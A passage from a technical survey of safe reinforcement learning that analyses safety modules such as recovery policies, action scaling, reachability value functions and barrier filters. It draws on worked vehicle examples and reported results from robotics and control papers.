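The simulated tasks were three navigation problems, a maze that the agent saw only in images, and two block-lifting problems. In a physical test, a surgical robot arm used camera images to reach a target without touching obstacles. The researchers ran each simulated experiment ten times and the physical one three times. For comparison, they trained plain SAC and five SAC-based methods that handle safety through the training objective or the reward.

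The main measure used to evaluate Recovery RL was the number of successes divided by the number of violations, with 1 added to both. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation and 3 times higher on the robot. The ratio does not show how many violations occurred. An agent with 100 successes and 9 violations scores 10.1, and so does one with 1,009 successes and 99 violations.

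The researchers also recorded how many of the remaining violations occurred while the recovery policy was already in control.

| Task | Network as recovery policy | Planning with a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Block lifting | 95% | 98% |
| Block lifting with a moving obstacle | 55% | 27% |
| Maze, images only | 72% | 58% |
| Robot arm, images only | 0% | Not tested |

The critic gave a warning before most violations in the maze and ordinary block-lifting tasks, but the recovery policy did not prevent them. On the robot arm, the critic gave no warning before any violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues point out that this table counts a violation as a recovery failure even when the warning came too late for any policy to prevent it.

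### Certain failures below the threshold

The discount can make warnings late even if the critic has no errors. In the simplest navigation task, the discount γ_risk was 0.8 and the risk threshold ε_risk was 0.3. A certain failure k steps ahead has a risk value of 0.8^k, which is 0.33 at five steps and 0.26 at six. The recovery policy is therefore triggered at five steps, but the module allows an action that is certain to lead to failure six steps later. The critic gives about the same value to a one-in-three chance of failure at the next step, so its output can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

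This matters little in the navigation tasks, because the point can turn away from an obstacle within a few steps, but it matters more for a system with inertia. The vehicle 8 m from the wall at 10 m/s hits it during the twelfth 0.1-second step, even under full braking. With γ_risk = 0.8, the risk is 0.8¹² ≈ 0.07, so the module lets the vehicle continue. The recovery policy takes control half a second before impact, when it can only reduce the speed of the collision.

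A lower threshold would catch such states earlier, but it would have to be around 0.01, because full braking from 10 m/s takes 20 steps and 0.8²⁰ is about 0.012. At that level, small errors in the network's output would determine whether the module intervenes. Raising γ_risk to 0.99 gives a value of 0.82 for a failure 20 steps ahead. But Thananjeyan and colleagues found that too high a γ_risk spreads high risk estimates over much of the state space, which makes safe and unsafe states hard to tell apart.

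The critic also estimates risk under the current policies, which keep changing. A state may have a high risk estimate only because the recovery policy has not yet learned to escape from it. The set of permitted actions changes with every update, and nothing ensures that these actions keep the system in an invariant safe set. Thananjeyan and colleagues leave formal guarantees to future work.

### Scaling the actions of SAC and TD3

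Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling*, use a cost critic without a threshold or a recovery policy. Their module, which they call a regulator, is a network that multiplies each component of the proposed action by its own factor ρ between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the regulator to reduce the average of

βQ_c(s, ρa) − λ log ρ,

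with the logarithms summed over the components. The cost term favours small factors. The logarithm grows without limit as a factor approaches zero, so the regulator can't simply switch the agent off.

Suppose there is one component and the predicted cost is kρ, so that halving the action halves the cost. The loss is smallest at ρ = λ/(βk), or at ρ = 1 if λ/(βk) exceeds 1. Dawood and colleagues got their best trade-off with β = 10 and λ = 0.0015. With these settings, a predicted cost of 0.0003 for the full action gives a factor of 0.5, and a cost of 0.003 gives 0.05.

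The scaling factors are never zero, so the actor's gradient does not vanish as it does with action aliasing. However, the cost critic learns only from executed actions, while the regulator also takes as input the critic's estimate for the unscaled proposal. That estimate is an extrapolation when the regulator shrinks the action strongly.

Scaling down an action can prevent failure only if smaller actions are safer. If the policy accelerates the vehicle toward the wall, the regulator can reduce the acceleration to almost zero, but it can't make the vehicle brake because it only multiplies the action by a factor between 0 and 1. The vehicle then continues toward the wall at 10 m/s. Dawood and colleagues designed the method for costs that rise with the size of the action, such as those from high motor torques, and leave other constraints to future work.

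They tested it against five other algorithms on five locomotion tasks with a speed limit, using three training runs per method. The table gives the lowest and highest cumulative training costs among the comparison algorithms, as multiples of the regulator's.

| Task | Compared with SAC and regulator | Compared with TD3 and regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 8.4 to 41.9 | 12.8 to 64.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.7 to 28.4 | 1.2 to 19.8 |
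| Swimmer | 1.8 to 54.2 | 2.8 to 86.7 |
| Walker2d | 0.5 to 19.1 | 3.2 to 126.2 |
| Humanoid | 1.3 to 5.5 | 1.2 to 5.2 |

The paper's headline figure, up to 126 times fewer violations, comes from a comparison with PPO and a PID-controlled multiplier on Walker2d. Safety Editor, in which one SAC agent edits the actions of another, had only about three times the cost of TD3 with the regulator on the same task. It had half the cost of SAC with the regulator, but SAC with the regulator earned almost three times its return.

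Violations continued throughout training. In a test of robustness to noise, the cumulative cost without noise reached 412 after a million steps, including 24 in the last 100,000. With strong noise in both observations and actions, it reached 849, including 82 in the last 100,000 steps, and the return fell from 2,571 to 1,510. Dawood and colleagues set the permitted cost to zero in their problem statement, but the regulator only balances predicted cost against the size of the action, and they do not prove that it keeps the system safe.

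### The reachability value function

A discounted sum gives less weight to a failure the further ahead it lies. Reachability analysis avoids this by considering only the worst moment of a run. It starts from a safety margin g(s), a number that is negative exactly in the failure set. The value V(s) is the smallest margin that occurs in a run from s if the controller acts as safely as possible. For a system without randomness,

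V(s) = min(g(s), max over a of V(s′)).

The smallest margin occurs either now, where it is g(s), or later, where it is the value of the best next state.

For the vehicle, let g be the distance d to the wall, which is negative beyond it. Then V is d − v²/10, the same function as the barrier built from full braking. At 8 m and 10 m/s, g is 8 but V is −2. V is equally negative whether the collision is one step or twelve steps away.

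The states with V(s) ≥ 0 form the largest invariant safe set. If V(s) ≥ 0, both terms in the minimum are non-negative. The state is not a failure because g(s) ≥ 0, and some action leads to another state in the set because the largest V(s′) is non-negative. The set is therefore safe and invariant. It is the largest such set because the controller can keep the margin non-negative forever from any state in any invariant safe set, so V is non-negative at every such state.

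With a bounded disturbance w, the equation becomes

V(s) = min(g(s), max over a of min over w of V(s′)).

The computation assumes that the disturbance takes its worst value after the controller has chosen its action, so the resulting set protects against every disturbance within the bound.

The simplest module based on V executes the proposed action if V(s) ≥ ε and otherwise executes the action that maximises the next value. The threshold ε must be at least the largest drop in V that one action can cause. If the vehicle is 10.5 m from the wall at 10 m/s, V is 0.5. One step of acceleration at 5 m/s² lowers it to −1.55, so ε = 0 would be too small. A module that checks the value after the proposed action would reject the acceleration even with a threshold of zero.

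A program can solve the equation numerically by storing V at every point of a grid over the states. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) did this for a small car with five state variables: two for position and one each for speed, heading and steering angle. The grid had about 91 million points, an average of 39 per variable, and took up 0.7 GB. At the same resolution, a sixth variable would raise this to about 27 GB and a seventh to about 1,000 GB. Hsu et al. and Oh et al. both put the practical limit at six continuous state variables.

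### Learning the value function with SAC

Reinforcement learning can approximate V without a grid, because the reachability equation has much the same form as the Bellman equation. But the undiscounted equation has false solutions. If no margin is below −5, for example, then V = −100 in every state also satisfies it, and a learner that started from those values would never change them. The usual remedy is a discounted version,

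V(s) = (1 − γ)g(s) + γ min(g(s), max over a of V(s′)).

With a discount factor γ = 0.99 and g(s) = 2, one update raises a value of −100 to −98.98, and repeated updates converge to the only solution. *MAGICS* (2024) interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the episode ends at each step.

The discount brings back a weaker form of Recovery RL's problem, because the value now includes some of the larger margins from early in a run. Suppose the vehicle is 9.9 m from the wall at 10 m/s. The true value of this state is −0.1, so the vehicle can't avoid a collision. With γ = 0.995, the discounted value is at least 0.25, so a module with ε = 0 would classify the state as safe. The error disappears as γ approaches 1.

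ISAACS learns the discounted value with a form of SAC. One network chooses the car's action, another chooses the disturbance, and a critic estimates the value of both together. For a stored transition, the critic's target is

y = (1 − γ)g(s′) + γ min(g(s′), Q′(s′, a′, w′)).

The control policy learns to raise the critic's estimate, and the disturbance policy learns to lower it. Both receive an entropy bonus. The disturbance policy updates more often so that it can adapt to the current controller. The program also keeps a list of the most successful earlier disturbance policies and draws the controller's opponent for each episode from it, which discourages the controller from adapting to a single opponent. Controllers that Hsu and colleagues trained against random disturbances were much less robust to worst-case disturbances.

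Because the car has only five state variables, Hsu and colleagues could check the networks against the grid solution. The critic classified 1.4% of states as safe when they were unsafe, and 20.4% as unsafe when they were safe. The learned controller failed from 10.4% of the truly safe states when it faced the worst-case disturbance. The learned disturbance was also too weak. In 12% of the states where the controller failed in the worst case, simulations with the learned disturbance predicted that it would stay safe.

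A convergence proof would not remove these errors. *MAGICS* proves that a similar training method converges to an equilibrium of the training objectives if training starts close enough to one. Even then, the trained network may differ from the exact V in some states.

### Checking the learned policy by simulation

A safety module can use the learned safety policy without relying on the critic's estimates. Hsu and colleagues, for example, simulate what would happen if the car took the proposed action and then followed that policy.

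1. It simulates the proposed action and H further steps of the safety policy, without disturbances.
2. It computes a linear feedback controller that steers the car back towards this path after a disturbance.
3. For each step, it computes a set containing every state the car could reach under any allowed disturbance.
4. It accepts the proposal if none of these sets touches the failure set and the controller stays within the actuator limits.

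If a later proposal fails the check, the car follows the path from the last proposal that passed. A poor safety policy causes more rejections, but it can't make a dangerous path pass the check. The module does not use the learned disturbance policy, whose errors could make a dangerous path appear safe.

The tests used 395 starting states from which the learned policy could avoid failure but the task policy alone could not. The worst-case disturbance from the grid solution acted on the car throughout.

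| Test for a proposed action | Runs without failure |
|---|---|
| Learned value at least 0 | 94% |
| Learned value at least 0.05 | 100% |
| Simulation with the learned disturbance | 99% |
| Simulation with all allowed disturbances, H = 50 | 100% |

The threshold of 0.05 also prevented every failure, but Hsu and colleagues had to choose it by hand, and it comes with no proof of safety. The filter that checked all disturbances intervened about as often as the filter with this threshold, and more often than the one that simulated the learned disturbance.

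The theorem for the full check covers H + 1 steps from the last successful check, or 5.1 seconds with H = 50 and steps of 0.1 seconds. A guarantee for unlimited time also requires the path to end in a known invariant safe set. The proof assumes that the computed sets contain the error from linearising the car's equations. Hsu and colleagues allowed for this error in their experiments by enlarging the disturbance bound by 5%, so the guarantee holds only where that margin is large enough.

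### When a safety module does not reduce the achievable return

A safety module that rejects too many actions can prevent the task policy from earning rewards. Oh and colleagues ask whether this loss is unavoidable. They compare an agent behind a module with the best policy that never enters the failure set. Their theorem has four main assumptions:

- The largest invariant safe set is not empty, and every training episode starts in it.
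- The system and the rewards do not change over time.
- The rewards are bounded.
- A perfect module exists and does not change over time.

There are also technical conditions, for example that the safe set is closed. The theorem then has three parts.

1. **Safety:** No run leaves the safe set during training, whatever algorithm produces the policies.
2. **Convergence:** An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems with fixed dynamics and bounded rewards also converges behind the module.
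3. **Optimality:** If a policy's return behind the module is within ε of the highest possible, then the policy and module together are within ε of the best safe policy.

The safety proof is the usual induction. For convergence, Oh and colleagues treat the module as part of the environment, as in the environment design for TD3. Since neither the system nor the module changes, the agent faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and existing convergence proofs apply.

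The optimality proof compares two Bellman equations. Behind the module, the agent maximises

r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE[V(s′)]

over all proposals a, where s′ follows from the executed action φ(s, a). The best safe policy maximises

r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

over safe actions only. A perfect module returns nothing but safe actions, and it can return every safe action, because it leaves safe proposals unchanged. The two maximisations therefore cover the same executed actions and have the same result. For γ < 1, each Bellman equation has only one solution, so the optimal values are equal. A policy behind the module also earns exactly the return of the actions it causes the system to execute, so a gap of ε in one problem is a gap of ε in the other.

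Oh and colleagues assume a perfect module throughout, but a valid one is enough for safety, though not for optimality. Suppose the safe actions run from −1 to 1 and the reward is −(a − 0.9)². A perfect module permits 0.9, which gives a reward of 0. If a valid module permits only actions from −0.6 to 0.6, the best possible reward is −0.09, however long the agent trains. A module can preserve the optimum without leaving every safe proposal unchanged. The comparison of the Bellman equations uses only the range of executed actions, so rescaling all proposals onto the full safe range would also work.

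The convergence theorem requires the safety module to stay fixed, whether or not the module keeps the agent safe. It therefore does not cover a safety critic that keeps learning, as in Recovery RL. The theorem also requires an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems. DDPG and SAC with neural networks have no such guarantee, so SAC may not find the optimum.

### Safety Gymnasium with two learned modules

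The theorem assumes a perfect module. Oh and colleagues could not compute one for their experiments because the robot in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, has 40 or 72 observation variables, depending on the task. Instead, they used reinforcement learning to train a reachability value function and a fallback policy, and built two modules from them.

The value-based module accepts a proposed action if the learned value is above a threshold. The roll-out module simulates the proposed action and then the fallback policy for up to 100 steps. It accepts the proposed action if the robot nearly stops (speed below 0.01 m/s) without colliding. Otherwise it applies the fallback action.

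The robot was a small car with two driven wheels. In the Goal task, it had to reach a fixed target without hitting any of four pillars or a square wall. In the Circle task, it earned more reward for driving faster along a circle and had to stay inside the wall. The comparison included plain SAC, whose episodes ended at the first violation, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), an on-policy algorithm that limits expected cost. The researchers trained each method five times, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

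| Method | Violations in training | Return on Goal | Return on Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with roll-out module | None | Similar to plain SAC | Highest |
| SAC with value-based module | Some, but fewer than both baselines | Similar to plain SAC | Similar to plain SAC |
| Plain SAC | Second most on Goal, most on Circle | Similar to both filtered versions | Below the roll-out version |
| CPO | Most on Goal, second most on Circle | Much lower, catching up with longer training | Very low, similar to plain SAC after longer training |

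On Circle, the roll-out version also learned fastest. Oh and colleagues suggest this is because the reward encourages high speed close to the wall, where an unprotected agent often crashes and loses the rest of its episode. On Goal, many direct routes avoid the obstacles anyway, so the module had less to prevent.

The violation counts cover only the training of the task policy. They exclude any collisions during the safety policy's earlier training, which took 2 million steps, 20 times the number used for the Goal task. For the value-based module, the researchers also tried several thresholds and chose the one with the best return and the fewest violations for each task, 0.4 for Goal and 0.1 for Circle. This is practical in a simulator, but on a physical robot these trials would involve real violations.

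The returns are consistent with the optimality theorem but don't test it directly, because neither module is perfect and nobody knows the return of the best safe policy on these tasks. On Circle, the roll-out version beat plain SAC, even though plain SAC could have chosen the same actions. Plain SAC had therefore not found the best policy within its training budget, and the difference in returns reflects how well each method learned in that time.

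### Why a stopped car makes the roll-out module valid

A proof supports the roll-out module's record of zero violations, and it does not depend on the accuracy of the value function. A stationary car that applies no torque stays where it is, and the pillars and walls do not move, so the stopped, collision-free states form an invariant safe set.

These states serve as the terminal set, as in the predictive filter. Whenever the module accepts a proposal, it has found a path to a stop, which the fallback policy can follow if the module rejects the next proposal. The car therefore only needs to begin each episode with a safe way to stop, and each episode started inside the wall and away from the pillars.

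The fallback policy learned to slow down near obstacles, or to turn on the spot until they were out of sight, though Oh and colleagues did not train it to stop. This behavior was enough for the module to find stopping paths. With a worse fallback policy, the module would reject more proposals, but those it accepted would still be safe.

The argument holds only if the simulation matches the real motion. In Safety Gymnasium, the same simulator can provide both, but a physical car has tyres and motors that differ from the model. The threshold of 0.01 m/s also relies on friction, because a car that kept rolling at that speed would cross the 2 cm safety margin in two seconds. A car that stops on a motorway may be hit from behind, and an aeroplane can't stop in the air. For systems like these, which are not safe at rest, the designer has to find another terminal set.

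### A joint value for reward and safety

The roll-out module still overrides the task policy abruptly. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, object that switching modules cause jittery control when the task policy keeps trying to cross the boundary. They train one policy on a value that combines the task with reachability. Without disturbances, and as γ approaches 1, that value satisfies

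Q(s, a) = min(r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′), Q_safe(s, a)),

where Q_safe is the reachability value of the current policy after action a. The safety value sets an upper limit on how much the expected reward can count.

Suppose one action has a task value of 40 and a safety value of −1, while another has 20 and 30. An action's joint value is the smaller of the two, so the joint values are −1 and 20, and the policy chooses the safer action. But the choice also depends on the units. If the second action's safety value were 5, its joint value would fall to 5, and the policy would prefer an action with a task value of 10 and a safety value of 8, although both are safe. Rao and colleagues therefore rescale the safety margin to match the size of the returns.

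The convergence proof applies to problems with finitely many states and actions, provided that the safety value adapts much faster than the joint value. The converged policy keeps the system safe at all times. In continuous control experiments with neural networks, violations at test time were close to zero but did not disappear. No separate module checks the actions, so an error in either value function can lead directly to a failure.

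## When the safety module is removed, added late or given wrong observations

A guarantee for a safety module covers the actor and the module together. The optimality theorem of Oh and colleagues, for example, assumes the same module is present in training and in use. Engineers may still want to remove the module after training. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) applies a barrier function only in simulation, citing humanoid robots' tight limits on computing power and inaccurate state estimates. Safety on the robot then depends on what the actor learned while the module was active.

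### Run time assurance on a pendulum and in docking

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, used PPO and SAC to train 880 agents, ten for each of 88 settings. They tested each agent in 100 episodes with and without a safety module. One task was to keep a pendulum within 1 radian of upright for 200 steps. In the other two tasks, one in two dimensions and one in three, a spacecraft started at rest 100 to 150 m from another and had to come within 20 m of it at less than 0.2 m/s. The speed limit fell from about 0.5 m/s at 150 m to 0.24 m/s at 20 m.

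The docking experiments used four types of module, each either explicit or implicit and using either switching or projection. Explicit modules test a formula for the safe set, while implicit ones simulate a fallback policy. The pendulum experiments used only an implicit switching module. Some agents received a penalty for each intervention, and others trained without a module, with or without a penalty for violations.

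On the pendulum, agents rarely became dependent on the safety module. SAC agents trained with the module but no penalty apparently failed in one of 1,000 tests without it. The exception was PPO trained on executed actions, whose episodes averaged only 65 steps without the module.

Docking in two dimensions gave a different result. The table shows PPO's success rate with and without the module, and the average number of speed violations per episode without the module.

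| Module in training | Docked, no penalty: with / without | Docked, penalty: with / without | Violations without module: no penalty / penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, switching | 85% / 83% | 88% / 89% | 155 / 1 |
| Explicit, projection | 96% / 23% | 93% / 80% | 127 / 153 |
| Implicit, switching | 92% / 34% | 73% / 46% | 148 / 148 |
| Implicit, projection | 96% / 19% | 95% / 77% | 115 / 156 |

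Docking success alone understates how much agents depend on the module. In the first row, unpenalised agents still docked in 83% of tests without the module, but they broke the speed limit in about two thirds of steps. Agents trained with a violation penalty and no module broke it only about once per episode. Hamilton and colleagues rate this second approach the most effective overall, and a module with an intervention penalty the most effective when training itself must be safe.

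The intervention penalty was only 0.001, so 200 interventions lowered the return by 0.2, while docking added 1. Each step above the speed limit lowered it by at least 0.1. Hamilton and colleagues say the intervention penalty worked so well with the explicit switching module because the module intervenes late, which leaves the agent more room to explore. But the module also seems to have let agents exceed the speed limit, so penalised agents may have learned from the larger penalty for speeding. With the module switched on, unpenalised PPO agents had a mean return of −22.5 and 242 interventions per episode. The interventions account for only 0.24 of that loss, whereas 242 steps above the limit would account for at least 24.

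The differences between types of module are also uncertain because training results varied widely. Agents with neither a module nor a penalty were trained under the same conditions in all four sets of two-dimensional experiments, but their success rate without a module ranged from 20% to 47%.

### Why training behind a module can leave an actor unsafe

Suppose the vehicle is 10.5 m from the wall at 10 m/s, and the actor proposes to hold its speed. The module brakes instead. If the replay buffer stores the proposed action, the transition pairs "hold speed" with the state that follows braking. The critic learns that holding speed here is harmless, which is correct while the module is running. Without the module, the same proposal takes the vehicle past the last point where it can stop in time. The critic could not have learned this from the stored transitions, because the module prevented the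 collision every time.

In the docking task, an agent without a module can learn that arriving too fast ends the episode with a reward of −1. An agent behind a working module never arrives too fast, so it can't learn this from experience. Among unpenalised agents in the two-dimensional task, PPO agents trained with a module broke the speed limit at 67% to 93% of steps after its removal, compared with 37% to 51% for those that never had one. The ranges for SAC were 62% to 69% and 32% to 42%. These percentages are average violations divided by average episode length.

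Hamilton and colleagues conclude that PPO became dependent on the safety module more often than SAC did. However, SAC rarely docked in any setting, partly because the rewards had been chosen for PPO, so its success rate could not fall much. SAC's violation rates suggest that it became dependent too, although it also often broke the speed limit when trained without a module.

Intervention penalties and Zhao's additional actor for trains are both meant to give the actor the missing information. Yang and colleagues instead combine the barrier filter with a reward for satisfying the barrier condition. They trained a Unitree G1 humanoid with PPO in simulation, and the real robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. Their proof covers a simplified model under a safe controller, so it does not guarantee that the unfiltered policy is safe.

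Removing the module during training can also reduce performance. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the agent chooses an action and how long to wait before the next control update. Disabling the module's override and its penalty shortened the average wait by 21% to 46% on three tasks. The experiment disabled both together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

### SAILR's safety bound without the module

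Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, designed an algorithm, SAILR, whose policy is meant to run without its module. Let Q_fail(s, a) estimate the probability of failure if the system takes action a and then follows the fallback policy, with later failures discounted. Let V_fail(s) be the same estimate when the fallback policy also chooses the first action. The module intervenes if

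Q_fail(s, a) − V_fail(s) > η.

The safety module rejects actions that are riskier than the fallback policy by more than a threshold η. After it intervenes, the fallback policy controls the system, but the learner's record of the run ends there with a reward of −1. The learner therefore gets data in which an unsafe proposal ends the run, without the system having to fail.

For the trained policy running alone, Wagener and colleagues prove that

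discounted failure probability ≤ V_fail(s₀) + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε,

where V_fail(s₀) is averaged over the starting states. The number σ limits how far Q_fail may understate the risk in one step:

Q_fail(s, a) + σ ≥ γE[V_fail(s′)],

with V_fail(s′) = 1 if s′ is a failure. The number ε is the gap between the policy's return and the best possible return in the modified problem, where interventions end the run. The theorem also assumes that failures are permanent, that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are zero after a failure, and that every state has at least one action the module permits.

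The penalty is effective because of the last assumption. Suppose the trained policy triggers the module with discounted probability p. Replacing its forbidden actions with permitted ones would raise its return by at least p, since each intervention carries a penalty of 1 and the other rewards are never negative. So if the policy's return is within ε of the best possible, p is at most ε. Runs that never trigger the module are the same with or without it, so removing it adds at most ε to the failure probability.

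The bound is informative only if its terms are very small. At γ = 0.99, a threshold of η = 0.001 adds 0.1 to it. Wagener and colleagues used η = 0.08 with a learned risk estimate and 0.2 in another task, which add 8 and 20. Because the bound is on a probability, any value above 1 excludes nothing. If the exact risk of a known fallback policy is used, η and σ can both be zero, but ε remains. Limiting its contribution to 0.01 requires a return within 0.01 of the optimum, on a scale that reaches 100. PPO, DDPG and SAC with neural networks don't guarantee a return that close.

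The experiments used PPO. A point robot earned rewards for following a circle that extended beyond its permitted region, and a simulated cheetah had to keep one body part within a height range. SAILR had far fewer violations during training than three methods that constrain expected cost.

On the cheetah, one version of the module predicted the height only one step ahead. There were no violations during training, but the policy was consistently unsafe when it ran without the module. Wagener and colleagues think the one-step rule left some states without a permitted action, so the policy could not learn from the penalty what to do there. Policies trained with a module that planned 16 steps ahead were consistently safe without the module.

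### Adding a module to a frozen policy

A designer may also add a module to a policy that will not be trained further. A valid module still keeps the system safe, but the policy may perform the task worse. The policy learned from states that its own actions led to, and an intervention can take the system to other states. For example, after the fallback policy turns a robot away from an obstacle, the robot may face a direction that was rare in training, and the actor's next proposal may be poor or unsafe again.

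The actor and the fallback can also undo each other's actions. Suppose a vehicle has a speed limit of 10 m/s, its actor always proposes to accelerate at 5 m/s², and the fallback brakes at 5 m/s². At 9.8 m/s, accelerating for another 0.1 seconds would take it to 10.3 m/s, so the module brakes and the speed falls to 9.3 m/s. The module then permits the next acceleration, which brings the speed back to 9.8 m/s, and the cycle repeats five times a second. At that speed, a projection module would instead reduce the acceleration to 2 m/s² and then hold the vehicle at 10 m/s. Projection does not always prevent abrupt control, though. Plain PPO chattered in Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' quadrotor tests.

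Hamilton and colleagues also added modules to agents that had trained without one. For PPO agents trained with a violation penalty, this changed the docking rate by less than three percentage points in seven of eight settings. In the eighth, which used an implicit projection module in three dimensions, the rate fell from 80% to 3% because the module intervened at every step. In two dimensions, the explicit projection module changed 135 actions per episode, although the agents broke the speed limit only about once per episode without it. Modules could help less careful agents more, and an implicit switching module raised the docking rate of PPO agents trained without the penalty from 27% to 73%.

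*Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics* (Chen and Nan, 2026) presents a learned safety module for frozen task policies. A critic estimates the risk of a collision and a penalty for coming too close to obstacles. The module executes low-risk actions unchanged, makes a small correction at moderate risk, and hands control to a recovery policy at high risk. The critic and the recovery policy keep learning while the module runs, so they can adapt to the states that interventions lead to, but the task policy cannot.

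| Task | Measure | Policy alone | With module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | Episodes with a collision | 58.7% | 29.0% |
| Large maze | Episodes with a collision | 65.3% | 41.3% |
| Robot arm reaching past an obstacle | Episodes with a collision | 70% | 0% |
| Robot arm moving an object over a wall | Episodes without a collision | 9 of 150 | 130 of 150 |

The policy for the reaching task learned with SAC, and the other policies learned by imitating expert data. Every reaching episode succeeded with the module. On the task with the wall, the success rate rose from 90% to 95.3%. In one episode, the policy alone got stuck at the wall, while the module's corrections lifted the arm over it. Interventions can therefore lead a frozen policy into more useful states as well as unfamiliar ones.

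The table's zero collisions come from only 100 episodes, so the true collision rate could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. In the mazes, the module prevented at most about half of the collision episodes. Chen and Nan do not prove that any of their modules is valid.

### Sensor errors and delay

Both the actor and the module usually depend on sensors. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) showed that optimal policies for many constrained problems can become unsafe when their observations contain carefully designed errors, and proposed a training method that makes policies more robust to them. A module that reads the same faulty sensor needs separate protection. Chen and Nan argue that a final check can catch dangerous actions even from a compromised policy, but this requires the module's own readings to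 be reliable enough.

For the vehicle travelling at 10 m/s with maximum braking of 5 m/s², a module might start full braking exactly 10 m from the wall. If the range sensor reads 1 m too far, braking starts at a true distance of 9 m, and the vehicle hits the wall at

√(10² − 2 × 5 × 9) ≈ 3.2 m/s.

If the designer knows that the error never exceeds 1 m, the module can subtract 1 m from every reading. It then requires

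d_measured − 1 ≥ v²/10,

which ensures that the true distance is at least v²/10. This restores the guarantee, provided the vehicle starts in the smaller set and the speed reading is exact. The cost is a loss of usable space. With a correct reading, the vehicle stops 1 m from the wall, and with a reading 1 m too short it stops 2 m away. It can no longer do a task that requires it to park within half a metre of the wall, unless the sensor happens to read too far.

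A delay causes an error that grows with speed. If the brakes respond 0.2 seconds late, a vehicle at a constant 10 m/s covers 2 m before it starts to slow down. If an earlier command is still accelerating it at 5 m/s², it covers 2.1 m, reaches 11 m/s and then needs another 12.1 m to stop. The module must therefore command braking 14.2 m from the wall instead of 10 m. A module that tracks which commands haven't taken effect yet can use a smaller margin when the vehicle isn't accelerating.

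Steering around obstacles is harder, because an error can change which action is safe. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compares two existing approaches that assume a known error bound. The first checks the barrier condition at the estimated state and subtracts a margin, but it tends to permit collisions as the estimation error grows. The second looks for a single action that is safe in every state consistent with the estimate, which can make the filter too cautious. For example, if a robot can't tell whether it will pass an obstacle on the left or the right, each possible state may require steering in a different direction.

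*GUARDIAN* (2026) uses the second approach in a reachability filter that protects systems with perception models against perturbed observations. According to Rober and colleagues, it works only with a single control variable and becomes impractical for systems with many state variables.

Rober and colleagues combine the two approaches. They write the barrier condition as

A(s) + B(s)·a ≥ 0,

where A(s) is the rate of change of h without control plus the permitted rate of decrease, and B(s) is the action's effect on h. For an estimated state ŝ and a set U of possible true states, their filter requires

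min over s in U of A(s) + B(ŝ)·a ≥ 0.

The filter uses the worst case for A but only the estimated state for B, so it doesn't have to find one steering direction that works in every possible state. Once an action is chosen, a program can compute how much the error in B could lower the left side of the condition. If the action satisfies the condition by at least that much, it meets the true barrier condition in every state in U. Otherwise the filter gives no guarantee for that step.

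The effect of braking on h depends on the vehicle's speed but not on distance, so when the speed reading is exact, B has no error and the check always succeeds. The worst case for A is the shortest possible distance, which gives the same 1 m margin as before.

In a second version of the filter, Rober and colleagues replace the minimisation with a neural network, which they then adjust in simulated runs. This version is faster and less cautious than the first but has no formal guarantee. Both versions prevented collisions in tests on a simulated planar robot and a quadrotor with 12 state variables. A real four-legged Unitree Go2 robot hit an obstacle when using a standard barrier filter, because of errors in its position estimate, but crossed the obstacle field safely with the learned version.

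The error bound must hold for as long as the module runs. If a robot estimates its position from its own movement and the error grows by 1 cm per metre, a 1 m margin is enough for 100 m of travel. After that, the robot needs a larger margin or an independent position measurement.

### Wrong models of the system

A module with perfect sensors can still predict the wrong next state. Wagener and colleagues tested this by setting the mass in SAILR's module to half the point robot's true mass, which made the model overestimate the robot's braking by a factor of two. At the top speed of 2 units per second, the robot needed 2 units to stop, but the model predicted 1.

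When the module counted only actual failures as costs, the wrong mass led to a growing number of violations in training and a policy that was less safe when run without the module. Making the cost start to rise 0.5 units before the boundary greatly reduced the violations in training. This does not restore a guarantee, because the margin is smaller than the 1-unit error in stopping distance at top speed.

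*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles unknown dynamics by learning a set of possible models instead of one. Its shield excludes every policy that could be unsafe under any model in the set. If the set contains the true system, the shield keeps the system safe during training and use. The set is learned from data, so this guarantee holds with high confidence but not certainty. As the learned models improve, the shield can permit more policies, and the learner can approach the best safe return.
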